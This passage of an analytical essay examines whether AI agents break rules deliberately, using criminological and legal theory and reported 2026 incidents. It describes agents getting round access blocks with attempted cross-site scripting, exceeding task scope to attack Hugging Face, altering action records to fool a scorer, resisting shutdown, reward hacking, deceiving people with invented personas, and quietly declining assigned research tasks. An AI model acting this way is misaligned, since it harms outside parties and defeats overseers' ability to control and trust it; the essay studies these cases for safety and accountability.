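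The third category raises a different problem, because many crimes consist partly in what the offender knew or meant. Campedelli mentions an AI agent that bought illegal goods online, the Random Darknet Shopper. This Swiss art project spent a weekly budget on items it picked at random from a hidden marketplace, and one of its purchases was ecstasy. A person who did the same thing on purpose would have committed a crime. The program's behaviour matched the outward part of that crime, but it is much less clear that the behaviour was criminal, because nothing in the program was aimed at buying drugs.

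### A rule and the party that holds it

Lemieux and Abouzeid are more explicit about whose expectations count. They define autonomous AI deviance as an agent's departure from a rule held by a specified audience, which may be the user who set the task, the developer whose policy governs the model or a third party whose systems the agent touched. They also list "a safety constraint" as an audience, but a constraint is a rule, so some party must hold it. They deliberately leave the agent's state of mind out of the definition, and use words such as "sought" only to report what a reasoning trace contains. They also distinguish deviance from acceptability, because a developer may be content with a departure that harms a stranger.

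They applied this definition to 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026, including the intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. For each incident, they separately rated how confident one can be that an AI agent did it and how confident one can be about why. The first rating was usually high and the second usually medium or low. They sorted the incidents into eight types.

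| Type | Example | How the developer or evaluator responded |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a boundary to finish a task | Probing a data provider for weaknesses after an ordinary query failed | Prohibited it |
| Crossing a boundary together | Hundreds of agents joining the Hugging Face attack | Prohibited it |
| Fabrication | Inventing nine values and claiming to have copied them from a chart | Prohibited it |
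| Writing its own norms | Leaving notes that told later contexts to hide mistakes | Prohibited it |
| Quietly doing less | Declining part of a research task while the usual measures looked normal | Corrected it without condemning it |
| Intervening against a principal | Secretly putting zeros into an experiment it had objected to | Prohibited secret interventions but did not condemn open ones |
| Coercing outsiders | Publishing an attack on a programmer who had closed its code submission | Prohibited it |
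| Coordinating without agreement | Pricing agents settling on high prices | Prohibited it |

The fifth type shows why they don't treat all deviance as bad. In an experiment at Anthropic, one agent declined to invent new ways for models to misbehave. Later agents that shared its notebook also declined, and nobody noticed for three days. The agents had departed from the researchers' goal, but some people would think they were right to. Durkheim's point about Socrates could apply here, although nobody can tell yet whether people will later come to see the refusals as moral.

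Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that we should judge a departure by its means, because nobody knows the outcome while someone could still prevent it. They say a departure is open to review if it is authorised or within a stated scope, it is logged, whoever is entitled to object can see it at the time, and an accountable person can overrule it. An authorised departure sounds odd, since an agent with permission from the holder of a rule isn't breaking it. The condition makes sense if one party authorises what another forbids, as when a hospital tells its agent to ignore a ministry's notice, though the ministry's objection still stands.

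They acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They could include an incident only if somebody had noticed it and made it public, and they have no matching set of cases in which agents met a block and behaved well. Their collection therefore can't show how common such deviance is or what causes it. Only the UK AI Security Institute reported the total number of runs, with unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. Nearly all the incidents come from training, tests or research rather than ordinary use. Several belong to the same larger event, so they aren't independent, and the total depends on how one groups them. Counting every entry in their summary separately gives 21 incidents rather than 18. The judgements in the last column come from developers and evaluators, and nobody asked the programmer or the public.

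### A public file behind a block

One of their cases closely resembles the planner's. It comes from an investigation by Transluce, an independent laboratory. Between late May and late June 2026, an AI agent with an ordinary data-retrieval task tried to download a dataset from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cloudflare, a service that screens traffic to websites, blocked the download. Within minutes the agent tried cross-site scripting, an attempt to make a website run an outsider's code. When that failed, the agent got the same file, which was public, from the institute's pre-production server, where staff test pages before they go live.

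This case is separate from the Medicare breach, and it is less certain who was responsible. Transluce found three such cases involving different data providers and linked two of them to OpenAI's agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI пытались получить данные о здравоохранении* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ of reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes similar activity. More than a dozen OpenAI agents mentioned the institute over 300 times on a German website for developers. They were looking for figures on medicine spending in parts of Victoria, and when Cloudflare blocked them, they shared workarounds such as proxy servers and guesses at file names. ABC had not established whether these messages were connected to the Medicare breach.

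Anyone who scored the agent only on finding the dataset would have had no complaint. OpenAI takes a harsher view of its models' conduct in general. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises because they accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during training and evaluation in June. If the agent was OpenAI's, the company may have rewarded it for finding the dataset while condemning how it did so.

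The institute's rule is harder to state. It published the file, so it evidently didn't mind people having it. The block was an anti-bot measure, which suggests that the institute objected to automated downloads, or at least to something about this one. If so, the agent broke the institute's rule by the route it chose. But the filter may have stopped a request that the institute would have allowed, as filters also do with requests from people.

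Australian officials seem to have been more lenient than OpenAI about some of its models' activity. BOL News reports that they called the contact with three other government websites authorised access to public information, but it doesn't name the sites. If the institute's website was one of them, the government accepted activity that OpenAI apologised for. Jose and Thomas report that Albanese had been less definite, warning that three other health-related sites might have been affected.

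It helps to judge the attempted attack and the download separately. The table below applies the six questions that Lemieux and Abouzeid asked about each incident.

| Question | Attempted attack | Download from the other server |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone authorised it? | No | The file was public, but nobody had approved the route |
| Who could see it, and when? | Investigators, later, in an outside website's records | The same |
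| Could an accountable person have overruled it at the time? | Nobody is known to have been in a position to | The same |
| Was it within the scope of the task? | No | Yes, unless the task limited the route |
| Did the agent conceal it? | Not as far as anyone has shown | Not as far as anyone has shown |
| Who was harmed? | Nobody, since it failed | Nobody, as far as is known |

The attack broke a rule that practically every website owner holds. The download was a much milder departure from norms. A person who reached the same server through a search engine would have done nothing wrong, but the agent used this route after a refusal, which counts against it. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that the institute could easily have prevented the download by protecting its test server as well as its main site, but that this doesn't show it had a duty to do so.

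None of these verdicts required knowing what the agent intended, which is an advantage of defining deviance by a rule and the party that holds it. But the definition would also fit a badly written download script, so calling the agent deviant doesn't show whether it had a purpose.

### Borrowing Merton's goals

Lemieux and Abouzeid also draw on Merton to explain such incidents. In each of their three largest cases, an agent pursuing a goal found the approved route blocked and substituted its own, which they call innovation in Merton's sense. They add a condition from the sociologists Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, who pointed out in 1960 that innovators need access to illegitimate means. A person has to learn how to forge before becoming a forger, and the agent could use an unprotected server only because there was one.

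Merton's concept of innovation may not apply to an agent without a mind. A dammed river also takes another course when its usual one is blocked, and nobody thinks it innovates. To exclude the river, we have to say that the planner's agent was pursuing a goal. The weakest sense of goal-directed behaviour may be enough, because the agent changed its method when the first one failed and stopped when it had the file. It could then be an innovator even if it had no beliefs or desires.

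But Merton's innovator also has an attitude to the rules, since she knows the accepted means and uses others. An agent that mistook the block for a network fault would not resemble a student who cheats. The other four responses depend even more on attitudes. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the notebook refusals to ritualism because the agents kept up routine output without pursuing the main goal. The refusals could equally have been rebellion, if the agents rejected the goal and wanted a better one.

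Lemieux and Abouzeid recognize most of this. They use the other four labels only as descriptions, because the incidents don't show which goals and means an agent accepted. They rate the fit with Merton's theory as "partial" and drop a later version, general strain theory, because it explains crime by negative emotion. They also accept that specification gaming explains several incidents equally well. In their view, Merton's theory adds a different remedy, which is to give the agent a legitimate route to its goal or an approved way to stop.

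I think their definition of deviance applies to systems without minds, but their use of Merton applies only in part. It supports the prediction that agents will try other routes more often when the approved one is closed, but not the claim that they reject the rules they break. Researchers could test the prediction by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks under the same safeguards, as Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest. Some agents in the UK tests misbehaved even when their instructions were correct and they could do the task within the rules, which is some evidence that a blocked route isn't the whole explanation.

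### Offences that require intent

Lawyers can't leave out the offender's state of mind so easily. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft for American criminal law, sets out four levels of culpability. Suppose someone drops a brick from a bridge and it hits a car. She acted with purpose if she was aiming at the car, and with knowledge if she was practically certain the brick would hit it. She was reckless if she knew there was a serious and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway, and negligent if she should have known of the risk but didn't. The same damage can therefore be a serious crime, a lesser one or no crime.

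If an offence requires a person who intended the act, there may be no offender when an AI agent does the damage. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that improves a man's home internet by using a defence contractor's network, which the agents entered with default passwords. That is unauthorised access to a computer system, but the man only tapped "Yes" to a faster connection, and no programmer had that network in mind.

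Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a way round this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), which compares AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm. They describe two ways the law already deals with people and organisations whose intentions are missing or hard to find. A court can ascribe an intention, for instance by presuming that someone intends the foreseeable consequences of her actions. Or it can apply an objective standard, usually reasonableness, and ask only whether the conduct met it. A driver who injures a pedestrian has to pay if she drove less carefully than a reasonable driver would have, whatever she intended. Under their proposal, the people who build and use AI programs would have to meet the standard.

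Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think this concedes too much to the idea that intention is a private mental state. They argue that the law has always used intention as a tool for deciding who is bound, who is to blame and who must take care. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and then said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him to be serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

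Gervais and Nay therefore propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes but not others. A court would consider five factors: how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The system would not become a legal person, and the consequences would fall on the people and companies behind it. If the planner's agent accepted a website's terms, for example, the hospital might be bound by them. But a finding that the agent acted intentionally in one area of law would not make it guilty of a crime. Gervais and Nay reject criminal guilt for AI systems outright, because punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed and they think AI systems can't be.

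For criminal law, Gervais and Nay look instead at the decision to deploy the system. A hospital that knows its agents tend to get round access restrictions, and still tells them to always return a figure, may be reckless even if nobody there foresaw this particular breach. As evidence about how agents behave builds up, it becomes harder for companies to say they didn't know. Avoiding the evidence may not help, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Gervais and Nay also suggest making it an offence to create an unjustifiable risk, similar to existing offences that punish dangerous conduct before anyone gets hurt. They add that legislators would have to draft such offences narrowly.

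They support the second factor with an experiment. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a working web server despite faults such as missing software and wrong file permissions. It tried new approaches and never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations over software licences, agents also invented budget limits that their instructions had not mentioned. These results are relevant to what a company should expect from such systems, but they are weaker evidence of intention. An installation script never changes its objective either. The agent also changed its methods, but as we have seen, that has several possible explanations. Another AI system, Claude Code, built and ran the experiments and made the first assessment of the results with little human guidance, which is a reason to want a replication.

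Gervais and Nay's last two factors have even less to do with purpose. A system doesn't become more purposeful because nobody can explain it, or acquire intentions because its owner moves it from a toy shop to a hospital. Gervais and Nay would reply that they are not trying to describe the machine, and that treating it differently in different areas of law is an advantage. That is a reasonable position for a court. But it means that a judge's finding that an AI system acted intentionally would be poor evidence that it did so in any sense that matters to philosophers.

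Unlike all of these authors, Arbel and colleagues think the law will have to penalize AI agents directly, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. A competent agent, conscious or not, will refrain from an offence if the penalty sets back its goal more than the offence advances it. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign the system no duty to prevent anything, since it controls none of the conditions that produce its conduct. The argument for direct penalties is sound for an agent whose goals last long enough for a penalty to affect them. The planner's agent may not have had such goals. If its only goal was to find the average wait, it had achieved that goal before the ministry knew anything had happened, and a fine the following month would not set it back.

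## Telling a deliberate departure from a mistake

The ministry's server log can't show whether the planner's agent knowingly broke a rule, mistook the notice for a dead link, or thought the rule covered only that page. To tell these possibilities apart, someone has to change one thing about the situation and run the agent again.

### Four tests

A system departs from a norm deliberately if it represents the norm as applying to its act, the departure serves one of its goals, and it would have acted otherwise if that goal or its relevant beliefs had been different. The last condition rules out coincidences, such as the case in which a badly written program turned a line of the agent's reasoning into a file request.

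Experimenters can clarify the instruction to find out whether the agent had understood the norm, remove the benefit of departing from it to find out whether the departure served a goal, and change one of the agent's beliefs to find out whether the act depended on that belief. They can also repeat the run to see whether there is a stable pattern to explain.

| Test | In the planner's case | A deliberate violator would probably | A mistaken agent would probably |
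|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instruction | Say that the notice also covers the file server | Carry on at least sometimes | Stop |
| Remove the payoff | Give the agent the figure at the start | Leave the server alone | Still go there, if the detour is a habit |
| Change a belief | Say that the ministry has lifted the restriction | Use the server more often or more openly | Behave as before |
| Repeat the run | Set the same task 50 times | Get round the notice often, by whatever route is open | Do various things, few of them useful |

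If the agent carries on after a clear instruction, misunderstanding becomes a poor explanation. It is less informative if the agent stops, because it may have misunderstood before, but the new wording may also have given the rule more weight. For example, a child who stops running when her father says "I mean it" probably understood him the first time.

### An instruction to allow a shutdown

The best-known use of the first test came from a dispute in 2025 about Palisade Research's shutdown tests. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't ask it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did.

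Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought that even the second version was ambiguous, because the model was told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and found that it was trying to finish its task and showed little sign of caring about its own survival. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, even if the task was unfinished, Gemini stopped interfering, as did o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini.

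Palisade tested more models later that year, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Several still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, up to 97 per cent of the time in some conditions. The rate depended on how strongly the instruction was worded and where it appeared. Oddly, the models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers put the rules they most want a model to follow.

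Rajamanoharan and Nanda make the stronger case that self-preservation doesn't explain the model's behaviour in the original test. A model that wanted to keep running would have little reason to allow shutdown once someone told it which instruction took priority. But their result doesn't make the interference an accident. The model disabled the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish some maths problems, which is acting for a goal, at least in the thin sense, but it had no clear norm to violate. The later runs are better candidates for knowing violations because the instructions did forbid interference. Even then, a model that obeys a sentence in one position and ignores it in another may not be weighing the rule at all.

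### Systematic and random failures

Alexander Hägele and colleagues turned the fourth test into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They wanted to know whether capable models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. They ran models many times on the same task and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

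Suppose the true average wait is 14 weeks. One agent reports 18 every time, and another reports 10 in half its runs and 18 in the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second agent's answers average 14, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. A wrong goal or a wrong belief might explain the first agent's answers, but it is hard to think of a goal that would explain the second's.

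Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones in some experiments and more so in others. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

That is a useful corrective to stories about scheming machines, but the measure works less well for rule-breaking. Give a run 1 if the agent stops at the notice and 0 if it doesn't, with 1 as the correct result. If it stops with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

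incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

An agent that breaks the rule in one run out of ten therefore scores 0.9, whatever its reasons. But a rare violation can be deliberate, like that of a driver who speeds only when she is late. To detect deliberate violations, researchers would have to find out what the runs with violations had in common. They would also have to look within each run, since an agent might start down a forbidden route more or less at random and then follow it consistently.

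### When someone permits the shortcut

Researchers can also study whether a norm matters to a model by keeping the act the same and changing whether it is allowed. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating the tests, and it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging code meant for safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims.

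The researchers then repeated the training, this time telling the model in its instructions that such shortcuts were acceptable. The model still learned the shortcuts, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The reward and the cheating were much the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the change in instructions.

This suggests that the network distinguished forbidden shortcuts from permitted ones, beyond representing the steps of the trick, and that training on each had different effects. It isn't evidence that the model thought about the rule and decided to break it. Human writing often associates cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so a network that learned to produce forbidden shortcuts might have picked up the other behaviour by association. Permitting the shortcut would break that association without the model deliberating about the rule.

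### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can exploit a specified weakness in software. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone. Instead, many of the agents found one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

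Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

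There is strong evidence that many of the agents had a representation of the norm. They were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for any agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task, and found none. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes another agent, which called using a leaked access token "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution."

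An accident in the test's design gives some support to the second condition, that the departure served a goal. Some ExploitGym tasks can't be solved by the permitted method. OpenAI (2026) reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. We would expect a much smaller difference if the agents had broken the rules out of habit or for no reason. However, agents with unsolvable tasks also tended to work for longer, and OpenAI found that longer runs gave an agent more chances to explore and find the board. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra time rather than from a need to break the rules.

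### A false belief about the scoring

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to work out the flags. Many didn't submit them because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by a forbidden method. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag this way, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never introduced such a check, and the flags would have passed.

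This false belief is the best evidence in the incident for explaining what the agents did by their beliefs and goals. Agents spent days trying to learn about a check that didn't exist and looking for ways to mislead it, whereas a system that simply produced whatever earned a high score would have submitted its flag and finished. The agents' behaviour makes sense only if they were responding to the scorer they described, just as a man might search the kitchen for keys that are in his coat because he thinks they are in the kitchen.

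The belief could also be tested by running the agents again and telling half of them that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents wanted a passing score, they should submit the flag and stop attacking Hugging Face. If they kept attacking at the same rate, the traces would have been wrong about what was driving them. Nobody has reported running this experiment. The investigators couldn't query the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

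The agents' attempts at concealment followed the same belief. At least 20 per cent of those in the sample expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed small trial alterations. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to mislead the automated scorer. Agents very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read. Their concealment shows at most that they expected a particular check to reject what they had done. It doesn't show that they recognised they had wronged anyone, although people often treat concealment as a sign of guilt.

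### What the agents were after

Investigators agree about who carried out the attack but not about why. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, which they thought the company held. OpenAI also says that the agents were looking for answers online, and calls this reward hacking, or specification gaming for the sake of a reward. Wijk and colleagues, however, think that most of the agents wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

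To investigate this, they had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
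| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had been set to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A separate count of main motives classified about 60 per cent of agents as wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as wanting solutions or other agents' records. These figures favour the investigators' account. Many agents also already believed their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a solution, which favours the same account. But nobody checked the classifications in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent could want to see another agent's successful attempt either to copy the answer or to learn what the scorer accepted. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

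Some agents also reduced their own chances of passing by volunteering for experiments that could end their runs, so that the others could learn from the result. One had a large budget left but judged that its chances were already close to zero, and called the sacrifice rational. Another agent dismantled its own experiment just before finishing, having estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent. These decisions followed the risks and benefits the agents had written down, as we would expect if the calculations influenced them.

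It is less clear that the volunteers were being altruistic. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and found that some had also learned during training to use improvised channels. The volunteers may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and following an instruction isn't necessarily altruistic.

When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found that models had sometimes earned rewards by going outside the limits of a task, and that they did this more often as training went on. This explains where the tendency came from, whatever reasons the agents gave. But we still need the agents' false belief about the scorer to explain why those that already had the right flags kept working.

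### The agents that held back

A few agents stopped. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided that doing so would be too serious an ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked the board whether it should email a real person to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past a safeguard), and the third agent dropped it.

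The agents that refused ran on the same models as those that attacked and could see much the same messages. The models could therefore recognise the norm and act on it, which makes it harder to say that the attackers couldn't understand what they were doing. But refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

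OpenAI later ran something close to the first test. It measured how often models attacked systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in its products. The prompt encourages models to stay within bounds, so clearer instructions may explain the drop. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also wouldn't show that the original agents had misunderstood, because many of them had written that they were out of scope.

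The traces reached the public through several filters. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They checked some of its work by hand and found a number of errors. The broad facts, such as how many agents posted on the board, are much more reliable than any account of what a typical agent was thinking.

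### Runs where the rule was less clear

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month, during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. The difference suggests that something about Mythos 5 mattered as well as the exercise, though the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

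By the measure in "The Hot Mess of AI", a departure that happens in one run out of five is mostly random. Yet most of the actions are hard to see as unrelated slips, because they belonged to a single line of activity that one agent kept up over a long period. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

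It is harder to tell whether the agent knowingly broke a norm. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet connection they had been given. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise. The edited posts are reasonable evidence that it represented how the project's maintainer would react, but a card player who bluffs also represents how others will react, and bluffing is allowed in the game.

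Anthropic faced the same question about four incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems during exercises run by a partner. The models were told, falsely, that they had no internet access, and were not told which systems were in scope. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it revised this explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards deciding that they were in a simulation.

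Follow-up experiments led to the revision. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a version of the belief test, and it suggests that the simulation story was at least partly a convenient one. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had recognised that it was dealing with a real company but treated being able to reach a system as permission to use it. When researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, it attacked significantly less often. An internal research model had stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

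These results point to different failures in two models from the same developer. Opus 4.7 seems to have had a false belief about what it was allowed to do, and correcting the belief changed its behaviour. Mythos 5 seems to have settled on whichever belief let it continue. We hold people partly responsible for beliefs they adopt in that way. A man who buys a new bicycle for £20 in a pub car park and tells himself that it isn't stolen hasn't made an honest mistake. But his self-deception presupposes a wish to keep the bicycle, and the tests were supposed to establish whether Mythos 5 had a corresponding wish.

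### How far to trust a trace

Much of this evidence comes from reasoning traces, and a trace can leave out what caused an answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint at the answer to each question and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent; in the rest, the traces gave other reasons for the answer.

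Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, adds that success can make a false account look true. A system may act competently while its running account of why its actions work is badly wrong, and nothing corrects that account as long as the actions keep working. He thinks people who interpret the Hugging Face incident could make the same mistake as the agents.

Chen's models failed to mention things that had influenced them, which is a good reason not to rule out a deliberate violation merely because a system's trace shows no sign of one. It is a weaker reason to ignore a trace that states a rule and then gives a reason for breaking it, because it is easier to explain why a model would leave something out than why it would admit to breaking a rule. Even so, such a trace shows only that the network produced words about the rule. An agent trained on human stories might be just as likely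 to write "this is unethical" before carrying on as before stopping.

Researchers could test whether such sentences affect what an agent does. Because a model continues from its own text, they can stop a run, delete the words "peers doing it" or replace them with "peers have stopped", and see whether the agent still joins in. Sociologists have long argued that offenders excuse an act to themselves before committing it, but they usually hear the excuse only afterwards. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that an agent's trace comes before the act, so researchers can check whether agents that write excuses are more likely to go ahead, even if the excuses don't accurately report the agent's reasoning.

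In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a broader criticism, comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers were too ready to attribute human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what they were testing. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan, which could have been a new name for the animal or just two signs for two things in front of her. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed film of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from teachers.

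Quotations about sacrifice and the collective are open to the same doubt as the anecdote about Washoe and the swan. Somebody selected these striking lines from an enormous record, and the agents were reading each other's messages, so a phrase could spread because agents copied it from the board. This criticism applies less to the finding about the unsolved tasks, which rests on counting, and to Anthropic's experiments, which changed what a model had been told. Summerfield and his colleagues wanted more evidence of these kinds.

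### The argument over words

In the weeks after the reports came out, people also argued about how to describe what had happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account in which the agents formed three successive "civilizations". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports the reaction. The economist Christian Catalini objected that the model had not wanted to escape and the agents had not wanted to sacrifice themselves. He said such language drew attention away from companies racing each other at the expense of security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth shared this concern and also worried that readers might conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved rights. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, likewise argues that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience, and that the real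 danger was inadequate safeguards.

Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" for behaviour that could not be understood without them.

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, takes a more careful position than most of the critics. He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but he rejects the view that this is the only explanation worth having. People who hold that view, he says, stop asking where the "trying" came from and what the designers were trying to get the model to do, and responsibility then moves from the company to the machine. He also criticizes people who treat a model as fully predictable from its design, or who think that anyone who mentions its goals has been fooled.

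He is right that a company shouldn't be able to excuse itself by pointing to its agents' motives. OpenAI set tasks that could not be solved as intended, ran them with reduced safeguards, and had rewarded similar behaviour in training. All of that is true whether or not the agents had goals, just as a handler who trains a dog to bite is responsible when it bites someone, whatever the dog was after. Investigators still need to know what the agents were after, because hiding solutions more securely would do little about agents whose goal was to study the scorer.

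The philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that talk of goals is justified when it yields testable counterfactuals. This standard is stricter than Patel's, because almost any story can make sense of events once they are over, even the story that a thunderstorm is a god's anger. The claim that the agents wanted a passing score and believed that the scorer read their records implies that agents who learned the truth would have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. The claim that the agents had founded a civilization doesn't seem to imply anything further that a researcher could check.
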